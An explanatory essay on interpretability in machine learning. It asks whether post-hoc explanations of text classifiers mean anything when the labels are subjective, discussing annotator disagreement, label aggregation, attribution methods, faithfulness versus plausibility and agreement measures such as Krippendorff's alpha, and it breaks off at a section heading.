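# Can post-hoc explanations of a model be meaningful when the labels are subjective?

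## Explanations made after the fact, and labels made by people

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as comments into offensive and not offensive. Most classifiers now learn to do this from examples that people have labelled. The result is a very large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular comment was put in a particular category. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce post-hoc explanations, which are made after the classifier's decision and play no part in computing it. These explanations usually identify the words or pixels that most influenced the decision.

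Some labels can be looked up or measured, but subjective labels record a judgement. Attentive and competent people can disagree about whether a comment is offensive, whether a joke is funny, or what emotion a post expresses, without any of them being mistaken. A classifier trained on such labels still produces definite-looking outputs, and a post-hoc method will explain them as readily as any others, but it is less clear what those explanations explain. Most research on the problem concerns text, especially hate speech and toxic comments, and its results may not carry over to images or medical records.

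### From votes to a label

The people who assign the labels are called annotators. In *Ex Machina*, for example, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked workers on a crowdsourcing platform whether each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. They had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. Annotators had to pass a ten-question test, and they lost access to the task if their accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. At least ten people labelled each comment.

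The Wikipedia annotators still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is normal for subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) counts sentiment, humour, sarcasm, toxicity and emotion among these, and reports a score of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a widely used collection of posts labelled by emotion.

In an invented example, five annotators read the comment "Your generation wants everything for free." A, B and C call it offensive, but D and E do not.

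Training usually requires one label per comment, so somebody has to combine the five votes. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes majority voting as the most common method. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) still describes it as standard practice, but objects that it silences minority views on tasks that have no universal truth, such as judging toxicity. Under a majority vote, the invented comment goes into the dataset as "offensive", with nothing to distinguish it from a comment that all five annotators labelled offensive.

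Sometimes no label has a majority. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, a hate speech dataset that also records annotators' reasons. Three annotators labeled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They all chose different labels for 919 posts, which the researchers left out of their analysis.

Voting can also make the labels inconsistent. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues imagine two nearly identical sentences that contain the same phrase and go to different groups of annotators. Most of one group finds the phrase offensive and most of the other does not, so the sentences get opposite labels. The classifier then learns from noisy labels, even if every annotator was consistent. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. For the invented comment, that is 0.6 offensive and 0.4 not offensive.

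### From labels to a probability

A classifier computes a raw score for each category, and a final step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then compares the probabilities with the stored label by means of a loss, a number that grows as the match gets worse. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy, a very common choice:

loss = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to category i, and yᵢ is the target for that category. The training algorithm goes through the whole collection repeatedly, adjusting the weights slightly each time to lower the loss.

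The votes affect the loss through the target. If the dataset stores the majority label, the target for the invented comment is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive", and the loss reduces to −log ŷ. The loss is then 0.48 for an output of 0.62 and 0.11 for an output of 0.9, and it keeps shrinking as the output approaches 1. If the dataset stores the label distribution, the loss is lowest at an output of 0.6, and a more confident output increases it. A classifier trained on majority labels may still end up at 0.62 on this comment, largely because the same weights also determine its outputs for thousands of other comments, including similar ones with the opposite label.

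The number therefore means different things under the two schemes, as Wulczyn and colleagues point out. With distributions as targets, it is the predicted fraction of annotators who would call the comment an attack. With majority labels, it is the predicted probability that most of them would. These can differ widely. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment an attack, a majority of a random panel of five would do so about 68% of the time; if 90% would, the figure rises to 99%. Wulczyn and colleagues trained their classifiers both ways. Training on distributions gave much better predictions of the share of votes (a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.59 in their best model) and, more surprisingly, slightly better predictions of the majority label.

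Such a probability is awkward to check for the same reason. The usual check is calibration, which means that of all the cases where a classifier reports 0.6, it should be right in about 60%. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this check breaks down when "right" means "matches the majority". Suppose a classifier reported a 0.6 probability of "offensive" for every comment that three out of five people called offensive. It would match the split in votes exactly, but it would look badly underconfident because the majority label for those comments is always "offensive".

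These scores have been widely used. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was the standard tool for years, though Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) sorts 223 research papers by how they used it: 83 as a baseline for other toxicity detectors, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, and 29 to filter language models' training text.

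### Attributions, counterfactuals and written reasons

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, describes the usual post-hoc arrangement, in which an external method explains the predictions of a given model. A language model can also write an explanation of its own output when asked. The explanation commonly takes one of three forms.

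An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. There are many ways to compute one:

- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, all-zero vectors in place of the words) to the actual input, and adds up how steeply the output responds to each part along the way.
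- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reveals the parts of the input one at a time, notes how far each shifts the expected output, and averages the shifts over every possible order.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sends the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it at each step according to what each unit contributed and keeping the total constant.

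In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) extended Bach and colleagues' method from images to text. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so they ran the propagation back to those numbers and summed the scores for each word.

In all three methods, the scores given to parts of the input must add up to a total determined by the model's output. With Integrated Gradients, for instance, if a comment scores 0.62 and the baseline scores 0.10, the word scores must add up to 0.52. This requirement constrains the individual scores surprisingly little. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that meets it but gives every part of the input the same sign as the prediction, so no word in a comment the model labels "offensive" could count against that label.

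Reputable methods can also disagree on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input determines the output at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can change from baseline to actual value, and it gives each input half the credit, because neither raises the output while the other is still at 0. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

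A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the invented comment, it might be that the classifier would have chosen the other category if the comment had opened with "Some people want" instead of "Your generation wants". This is easy to check by running the classifier on the altered comment. A cruder version deletes words instead. Lyu and colleagues warn that deletion can leave nonsense, and a classifier's confidence may drop because its training data contained no such input, whether or not the deleted words mattered.

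The remaining form is a written reason, such as "The comment insults young people as a group." Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets of human explanations, note that free text need not stay within the words of the input. This is useful here because what makes the comment offensive, if it is, may be a stereotype about young people that appears nowhere in its six words. But a written reason can also include considerations that had no part in the classifier's computation.

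### Faithful or merely convincing

Researchers judge explanations by two main standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Most later work follows the distinction made in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by removing the words that the explanation scores highly and measuring how the model's output changes. They commonly test plausibility by comparing the explanation with the words that human annotators picked out. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech classifiers, reports separate measures for each.

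An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could understand it. If researchers asked people which words mattered most to their own judgement of a comment, and presented the answers as an explanation of the model, that explanation would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

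Plausible but unfaithful explanations occur in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies the reason for a classifier's decision. Because the generator has learned to write as people do, its explanations easily sound plausible, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the classifier reached its decision. They think such explanations may be the worst possible kind when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

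An explanation can also be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show how the classifier made its predictions.

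Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of tests of faithfulness because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model that well, they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels provided by people, since a method ought to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An explanation that looks wrong may still be faithful. Suppose an attribution for a film review puts its weight on "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". Lyu and colleagues observe that the method may have misdescribed a sensible model, or it may have correctly described a model that does rely on those words.

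### Five annotators, one attribution

Annotators can explain themselves as well. The words that an annotator marks in support of a label, or the reason that an annotator writes, make up a human rationale. Mathew and colleagues collected the marked kind for posts that the majority had called hateful or offensive, and annotators highlighted between five and six words per post on average. (The person who marked the words was not always the person who had chosen the label, although the researchers tried to arrange it.)

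In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) classes the words people mark as reasons for a label as evidence, and argues that evidence alone does not explain the label because it leaves out how the words lead to it. The instructions also matter. In one sentiment study Tan found, people were asked to mark the most important words that would tell someone to see a film. In another, they were asked to mark all words reflecting the sentiment. There is no reason to expect people to mark the same words under both instructions.

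Suppose the annotators are also asked to mark whatever makes the invented comment offensive. D and E do not find it offensive, so they have nothing to mark.

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | offensive | "Your generation" |
| B | offensive | "wants everything for free" |
| C | offensive | "Your generation wants everything" |
| D | not offensive | none |
| E | not offensive | none |

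A and B chose the same label but marked no words in common. A seems to object to the way the comment lumps a whole age group together, and B to the accusation of greed, though the marks alone cannot confirm either reading. C marked all of the words A marked and half of those B marked.

A classifier trained on majority labels gives the comment a 0.62 probability of being "offensive". This is close to the three-fifths share of the vote only by coincidence, since the classifier was not trained to predict that share. An attribution method assigns most of the score to "Your generation". A would probably agree with that, B would say it had missed the point, and D and E would object that there is no offensiveness to explain. What, if anything, has the attribution shown?

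## What makes a label subjective

The split over "Your generation wants everything for free" could have several causes. D may have clicked the wrong button. E, who saw the comment without the rest of the thread, may have taken it for a parody of how older people talk. The instructions may have left open whether a remark about an age group can be offensive, so A assumed it could and D assumed it could not. Or all five may have understood both the comment and the question the same way, but disagreed about how much a sneer at young people matters.

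A label is fully subjective only when annotators disagree because of the last of these causes, a difference in values or experience. One test is whether they would still disagree if they all paid attention, had all the relevant context and understood the question in the same way. Nobody can run that test on a whole dataset, and real datasets mix all four causes, often within a single example.

### Why annotators disagree

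Different causes call for different remedies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining or removing annotators who make errors, rewriting ambiguous instructions, and reprocessing or dropping examples that contain too little information. Managers often don't identify the cause before acting. The paper cites a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although low agreement on that scale was more likely caused by a fault in the task or the data.

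*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives examples of vague instructions and ambiguous inputs. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators may mark Berlin as a location or as an organisation if the guidelines don't cover cities that stand for governments. A post containing a reclaimed slur is ambiguous because annotators need to know who wrote it to tell whether it is hate speech.

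Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to count how often each cause of disagreement occurred in 2,574 tweets about covid-19, the US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter. Five crowdworkers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and had split three to two or four to one. A linguist then read the tweets and assigned each a main cause.

| Main cause | Three-to-two splits | Four-to-one splits | Share of all tweets |
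|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 996 | 703 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | 302 | 201 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 142 | 14% |
| Sloppy annotation | 2 | 10 | 0.5% |

The share of sloppy annotation is probably so small in large part because the dataset had strict quality control, as Sandri and colleagues acknowledge, and a less careful project would find more. The 66% figure is less reliable. The linguist saw only the tweets and inferred personal bias largely from the topic, assuming that people disagree about a tweet on a divisive subject because of their politics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) criticises this as treating the annotator's identity as a property of the text. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets agreed only moderately with the first. About 40% of the tweets also received more than one cause, and the table counts only the most probable one.

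Asking the annotators gives better evidence, though so far on a small scale. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) had three people answer a series of questions about what each Reddit comment implied, such as whom it was about and whether it accused them of bad behaviour. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments that all three considered to have a toxic implication, with each other's answers in front of them. Their original answers were identical for between 34% and 82% of these comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and accepted some differing answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining differences to subjectivity, and disagreements they could not trace to any of the listed causes affected at most 9% of comments on any one question.

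These proportions are not comparable with those of Sandri and colleagues. When annotators in *ToxiREX* called a difference subjective, they usually meant that they had interpreted the comment differently, and Sandri and colleagues would have classified many such cases as ambiguous. There is also no standard list of causes of disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on toxic comments, has a separate category for "true" randomness, for example.

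### Disputes that argument does not settle

Annotators can still disagree when slips, missing context and vague instructions have been ruled out. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) argues that some disputes of this kind are more than differences in taste. If one person says a picture is painted in oils and another says tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can look more closely at the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may well disagree about what "work of art" means, and inspecting the paint won't help. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. He considers these disputes genuine because each side has decent arguments and evidence, even though no argument can end them.

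Gallie imagines a championship in a game something like skittles. The title goes to whichever team plays best, but there are no judges and no points system. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and the supporters of each call their own team the champions. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everybody can admit that it is the "effective" champion without admitting that it plays best. In much the same way, people can accept that a label won the majority without accepting that it is the right one.

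Not every endless argument qualifies. Gallie sets seven conditions:

1. The concept credits something with value.
2. The valued thing has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
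6. All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the rivalry between them helps to keep up or develop what was good in the exemplar.

Democracy is one of Gallie's real cases. Some people think it mainly means that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching office, and others that citizens continuously take part in political life. Gallie concedes that none of the real cases fits all seven conditions precisely.

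"Offensive" meets some of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Intent, wording, target and likely harm can all count towards it, people weigh them differently, and standards change. But Gallie's concepts express approval while "offensive" expresses disapproval, there is no exemplar of offensiveness that everyone recognises, and an annotator working alone may not know what criteria other people use. The missing exemplar matters because Gallie added the last two conditions to separate contested concepts from confused ones, where people use one word for different things and only think they disagree. Annotators A and B, who gave the same label but marked different words, may be in that position and could have answered different questions.

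Research on language data has adopted the broader term "human label variation". In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) defines it as plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The term covers differences in values, but also ambiguous examples, uncertain annotators and questions with several correct answers. A dataset can therefore have a lot of human label variation without having many labels that are subjective in the full sense.

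### Asking for a view or applying a rule

Whoever builds a dataset can decide how much room to leave for annotators' own views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people report their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a rule that somebody else has written, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive annotation, while a social media company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive annotation. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets aim at neither. The Wikipedia comments described earlier seem to be an example, since annotators had to use their own judgement about what counted as a personal attack, yet lost access to the task if they got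 too many test questions "wrong".

Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference the instructions make by having three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
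| A question about meeting the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

The annotators who got the short definition were told there were criteria to meet, but they agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal feelings, and the same tweets tended to divide both groups. Telling annotators that a standard exists seems to do very little unless they also learn in detail what it is.

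A detailed rule can make a contested label checkable. Suppose the guidelines call a comment offensive if it attributes a bad trait to an age group. D's label of "not offensive" is then a mistake, and a supervisor can point to the clause D overlooked. If D had only been reporting a personal view, the supervisor could object only that D did not really hold it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they applied to each example. Most projects lose that information, so an outsider who doubts a label has to guess which part of the rule the annotator applied.

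Applying the rule settles only whether the comment breaks it, not whether the comment is offensive or the rule is a good one. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and scholarly definitions of hate speech differ substantially in scope and threshold. Two projects can therefore apply their own guidelines correctly and give the same post opposite labels. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the rule down, because people can then challenge it, but they accept that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

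### Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss's kappa is one of many measures of agreement. Another common one is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff. The documentation of *krippendorffsalpha*, a package for the statistical language R, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between annotators who labelled the same example. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were spread across the examples at random. Alpha has the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

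As a small case, take the invented comment and three others, each labelled by the same five people.

| Comment | Offensive | Not offensive | Pairs of annotators who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your generation wants everything for free." | 3 | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Second comment | 5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Third comment | 0 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Fourth comment | 1 | 4 | 4 of 10 |

Five annotators form ten pairs. On the first comment, three chose "offensive" and two did not, so six pairs disagree. Over all four comments, 10 of the 40 pairs disagree, so Dₒ is 0.25. Dₑ is calculated by pooling all 20 labels, of which 9 are "offensive" and 11 are not. Of the 190 possible pairs in this pool, 9 × 11 = 99 disagree, so Dₑ is 99/190, or about 0.52. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.52, which by coincidence is also about 0.52. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) also covers missing labels and other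 kinds of scale.

Alpha depends on the mix of examples as well as on the annotators. Suppose all five had called the second comment inoffensive instead of offensive. They would still agree on as many pairs, but only 4 of the 20 labels would be "offensive". Chance would produce more agreement, so alpha would drop to 0.26. A low alpha in a dataset where offensive comments are rare may partly reflect their rarity.

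Alpha also doesn't distinguish a slip from a difference of opinion. If the lone "offensive" vote on the fourth comment was a misclick, correcting it raises alpha from 0.52 to 0.70, although nobody has changed their mind. A high alpha can also mislead, because annotators can agree by sharing a misunderstanding, as Harvey and colleagues point out. They suggest also checking whether annotators give the same label when they see an example again later, since a settled opinion is much more likely to recur than a random slip. They cite a count of only 56 papers that reported such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of research on language technology.

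### When annotators reject their own labels

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around a second look of this kind. In textual entailment, also called natural language inference, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The dataset's 500 examples come from a collection already known for disagreement.

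In the first round, four annotators gave each example one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 label-reason pairs. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each example, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A pair is called self-validated if the annotator who wrote it endorses it in this second round. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it endorse their own reason for it.

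In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price, and all four annotators later accepted both of their reasons. Another chose contradiction because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator rejected their own reason in the second round, so contradiction was counted as an error, even though two other annotators still found the reason convincing.

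Across the dataset, annotators failed to endorse 221 of their own 1,933 pairs. Excluding those pairs removed 129 of 878 labels (15%), counting each label once per example. The average number of labels per example fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit when two annotators' sets of labels overlap, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only the pairs that most of an annotator's colleagues accepted. The rise to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks, because discarding the labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement among the remaining labels.

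On subjective tasks, letting annotators judge whether their own labels are errors prevents a majority from overruling a minority view just by outnumbering it. But the method misses any misunderstanding that an annotator holds consistently, and it treats a change of mind as the correction of an error. The second problem may not matter much in entailment, since an annotator who spots a flaw in an inference has usually learned something. It could matter a good deal with offensiveness. If C reads D's reasons a month later and decides that the comment about young people is harmless after all, C may have noticed a mistake or may simply have been persuaded. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses the data statistically, using the two rounds to estimate how difficult each example is and how far annotators differ from one another in stable ways. That helps with patterns across many examples,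 but it would not settle which of these happened in C's case.

### Four hard cases

Whether a label is subjective depends on the question as well as the input. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pictures of animals. People will normally agree on whether each picture shows a cat or a dog, but not on whether the animal is calm, neutral or playful. In the paper's own project, students rated the hair visible in photographs of skin lesions as none, some or a lot. Raumanns and colleagues call this subjective, but much of the disagreement might disappear if the instructions said what percentage of the picture counts as "a lot". Many of the students asked for clearer guidelines.

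Offensiveness is the clearest example of a label that people can still dispute after such repairs. One tweet quoted by Sandri and colleagues predicts that the second wave of covid is "about to be a bitch". Its meaning is clear, but some people find the word hurtful while others barely notice it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* criticises Google's toxicity classifier for treating toxicity as a property of the text when it depends on the reader. Other disputes about offensiveness, such as those over reclaimed slurs, depend on context, and more information about the author could resolve them.

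The sentiment of a film review is usually not fully subjective, even when annotators disagree about it. If a review said "My uncle would love this film," annotators would have to guess what the reviewer thinks of the uncle's taste. The reviewer knows the answer, and a star rating would probably reveal it, so the annotators are missing a fact. A review that praises the acting and calls the plot tedious raises a different problem, because the available labels may not include "mixed". Sandri and colleagues mention a study that found about 30% of the tweets in a sentiment dataset controversial and proposed a separate "complicated" class for them. The label would be fully subjective if annotators were asked whether the review makes them want to see the film.

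Careful people disagree about textual entailment too. *On Human Label Variation and Explanations in Natural Language Inference* (Peng, 2025) gives an example in which the premise is that Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head" and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. The right label depends on whose head it was. In other examples, annotators differ over how probable a conclusion must be to count as following from the premise. Competent, attentive people can therefore give different labels without error, but the differences come mostly from the wording and the threshold, and seldom from anyone's values. This limits what *VariErr NLI* can show about offensiveness, where people may still disagree however much the wording is clarified.

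A label that marks an article as news or opinion can be objective or subjective. If it records the section in which the publisher placed the article, anyone can look it up, and the annotators could all be wrong about it. If it records whether the article reads like opinion, there is nothing to check it against except readers' impressions, and a reader who finds a news report slanted is not mistaken just because the publisher filed it under news. A dataset might store the same word, "opinion", in both cases, so anyone evaluating a classifier trained on it would need to know which of the two the label records.

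### A judgement and a count of judgements

Annotators D and E reject the judgement that the invented comment is offensive, but they can accept that three of five annotators called it offensive without changing their minds, because that is a fact about what five people did. It would be true even if one of the three had misclicked. Storing only the majority label makes it look as if the project established that the comment is offensive.

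A claim about a wider public, such as "most people would find this offensive", is also factual, but five votes are poor evidence for it. Even if the five annotators were a random sample, a 95% Wilson confidence interval, a standard choice for small samples, would run from about 23% to 88% of the population. Annotators are rarely a random sample. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion about a single example takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population. One study they mention recruited 641 people to judge toxicity in only 15 examples.

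## Three questions an explanation might answer

In the invented example, an attribution method gave most of the score for "offensive" to the words "Your generation". Somebody could offer that result as an answer to any of three questions:

- Why did the model give this output? Because "Your generation" did most to raise the classifier's probability of "offensive" to 0.62.
- Why do people give this label? Because the comment lumps a whole age group together, and annotators find that offensive.
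- Is the label right? Yes, because lumping a whole age group together is offensive.

One of these answers can be true while the others are false. The classifier may respond to "Your generation" only because those words appeared in many training comments labeled "offensive". B seems to have objected to the accusation of greed instead, and D sees nothing offensive in either part of the comment.

Researchers often confuse these questions. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticise colleagues who present a heatmap as proof that a model relies on the same parts of an object as people do and therefore deserves trust. They argue that an explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it, and that the two often differ. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine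 Learning*, find that researchers similarly confuse auditing a model with using it to learn about the world.

### The sceptical argument

Subjective labels seem to give a sceptic a quick way to dismiss all such explanations:

1. An explanation is meaningful only if it can be right or wrong.
2. What makes it right or wrong is the correct label and the correct reasons for that label.
3. Subjective tasks have no correct labels and no correct reasons.
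4. So explanations of decisions in subjective tasks are not meaningful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

It is reasonable to demand that an explanation can be right or wrong, but this applies to claims, not scores. Freiesleben and König consider it a misconception in their field that explanation methods can be wrong. Because people want simple explanations of complicated models, each method describes some aspects of a model and leaves out others. Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave different scores for the function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, and neither was wrong. But people usually infer something more from a score, such as that the classifier would have chosen the other category without the words "Your generation", and that inference can be false.

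The premise about correct labels and reasons is false if the question is why the model gave its output. Whether "Your generation" raised the probability of "offensive" depends on the classifier's weights and the input, so the answer would be the same if all five annotators had called the comment harmless. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, make a similar point about medical images. If an explanation of a tumour classifier doesn't match the area an expert outlined, the classifier may be responding to something outside the tumour, which its developers would want to know. The measures of faithfulness that Muscato and colleagues use don't require human rationales.

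The question is still hard to answer. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that the true importance of each part of the input differs from the correct label and is very hard to establish directly. Researchers have to test explanations indirectly, often by altering the input, and when a test fails they may not know whether to blame the explanation or the model's odd behaviour on altered inputs. This makes the truth about the model hard to find, but the sceptic has to show that no such truth exists.

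Asking why people give a label assumes that they do give it, which may be true of some people and not others, so the question must be about a stated group. "Why do people call this comment offensive?" seems to have one answer for A and another for B, but D and E don't call it offensive. An answer about a stated group can still be right or wrong.

An explanation of why annotators disagree has to cover more than which words matter. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looks at posts in the HateXplain dataset on which annotators disagreed over whether to choose "hate speech" or "offensive". For each pair of annotators, it divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked, so 1 means identical marks. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some pairs marked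 exactly the same words and still chose different labels. They most likely drew the line between the two categories in different places, although two people can also mark the same slur and understand the rest of the post differently. In either case, an attribution that matched their marks perfectly would not explain why they disagreed.

Asking annotators for their reasons doesn't fully solve this. Tan cites psychological research showing that people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for instance, people may use legitimate information to justify a preference based on race.

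### From the model to the people behind the labels

A faithful explanation of a classifier might be evidence about the people whose labels it learned from, but we would need evidence connecting the model to those people. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a grid, and a counter moves whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated. Someone could understand every step of this program and still not know whether any real neighbourhood became segregated that way, because institutional discrimination might have been the cause. Sullivan calls the lack of evidence connecting a model to the world "link uncertainty", and reducing it requires evidence from outside the model.

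An attribution likewise describes the classifier without showing what influenced its annotators. One way to learn more about them would be to show people the comment with and without "Your generation" and see whether their labels change.

Freiesleben and colleagues are more specific about what a model can reveal. In one of their examples, a linear model predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades. Its slope of 0.77 directly estimates how much higher the mathematics grade tends to be for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network given more information about each pupil predicts the grades better, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about pupils, so a researcher has to study how the whole network's output varies with its input. Even a well-designed study like this reveals only associations between inputs and labels, unless the researcher can justify further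 assumptions about causes.

A classifier trained on majority labels learns associations between the words of a comment and the majority vote of whoever happened to label it. A finding that "Your generation" goes with the label "offensive" would therefore describe how panels vote. It would not show that B voted with A for a different reason, or that D and E disagreed.

### Whether the label is right

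The sceptic's argument is strongest when somebody offers an explanation as proof that the label is right. Such an explanation works only if there is a correct label and there are good reasons for it. If the label is fully subjective, D and E have made no mistake, and there is no label that all five annotators would have to accept.

A written rule supplies a correct label and a correct reason, but it helps only in part because D can still object to the rule. Faithfulness to the model cannot settle whether reasons can make a decision acceptable to people who reject the label, because that is a question about justification.

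The sceptic has found a real problem with one use of explanations. The argument seems to apply to every use only because "right or wrong" can refer to an explanation's account of the model, its account of the annotators, or the label itself.

### Emulation and discovery

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, distinguish two kinds of task, which they describe as ends of a continuum. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects in pictures, human judgement is the standard, so people supply the labels and the model has to reproduce their judgement. In a discovery task, the labels come from events, such as whether a defendant committed a crime while on bail, and the model may pick up patterns that people haven't noticed.

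They studied a discovery task, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 800 real reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 by crowdworkers who had only imagined a stay, so whether a review was genuine did not depend on anyone's opinion. A simple classifier got 86% of the test reviews right. People reached only about 60% without its help, even after a tutorial. The classifier associated the word "Chicago" with fake reviews, apparently because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

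The weight human reasons deserve depends on the kind of task. Tan notes that people readily explain wrong labels and give reasons in tasks they perform badly. So on a discovery task, a model whose explanation differs from people's reasons may have found a better pattern.

Judging offensiveness looks like an emulation task, since the labels come from people and there is no hidden fact about the comment for a model to uncover. But human judgement is only a usable standard if people agree, as they mostly do in object recognition, Lai and colleagues' main example.

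### What an explanation of the model can add

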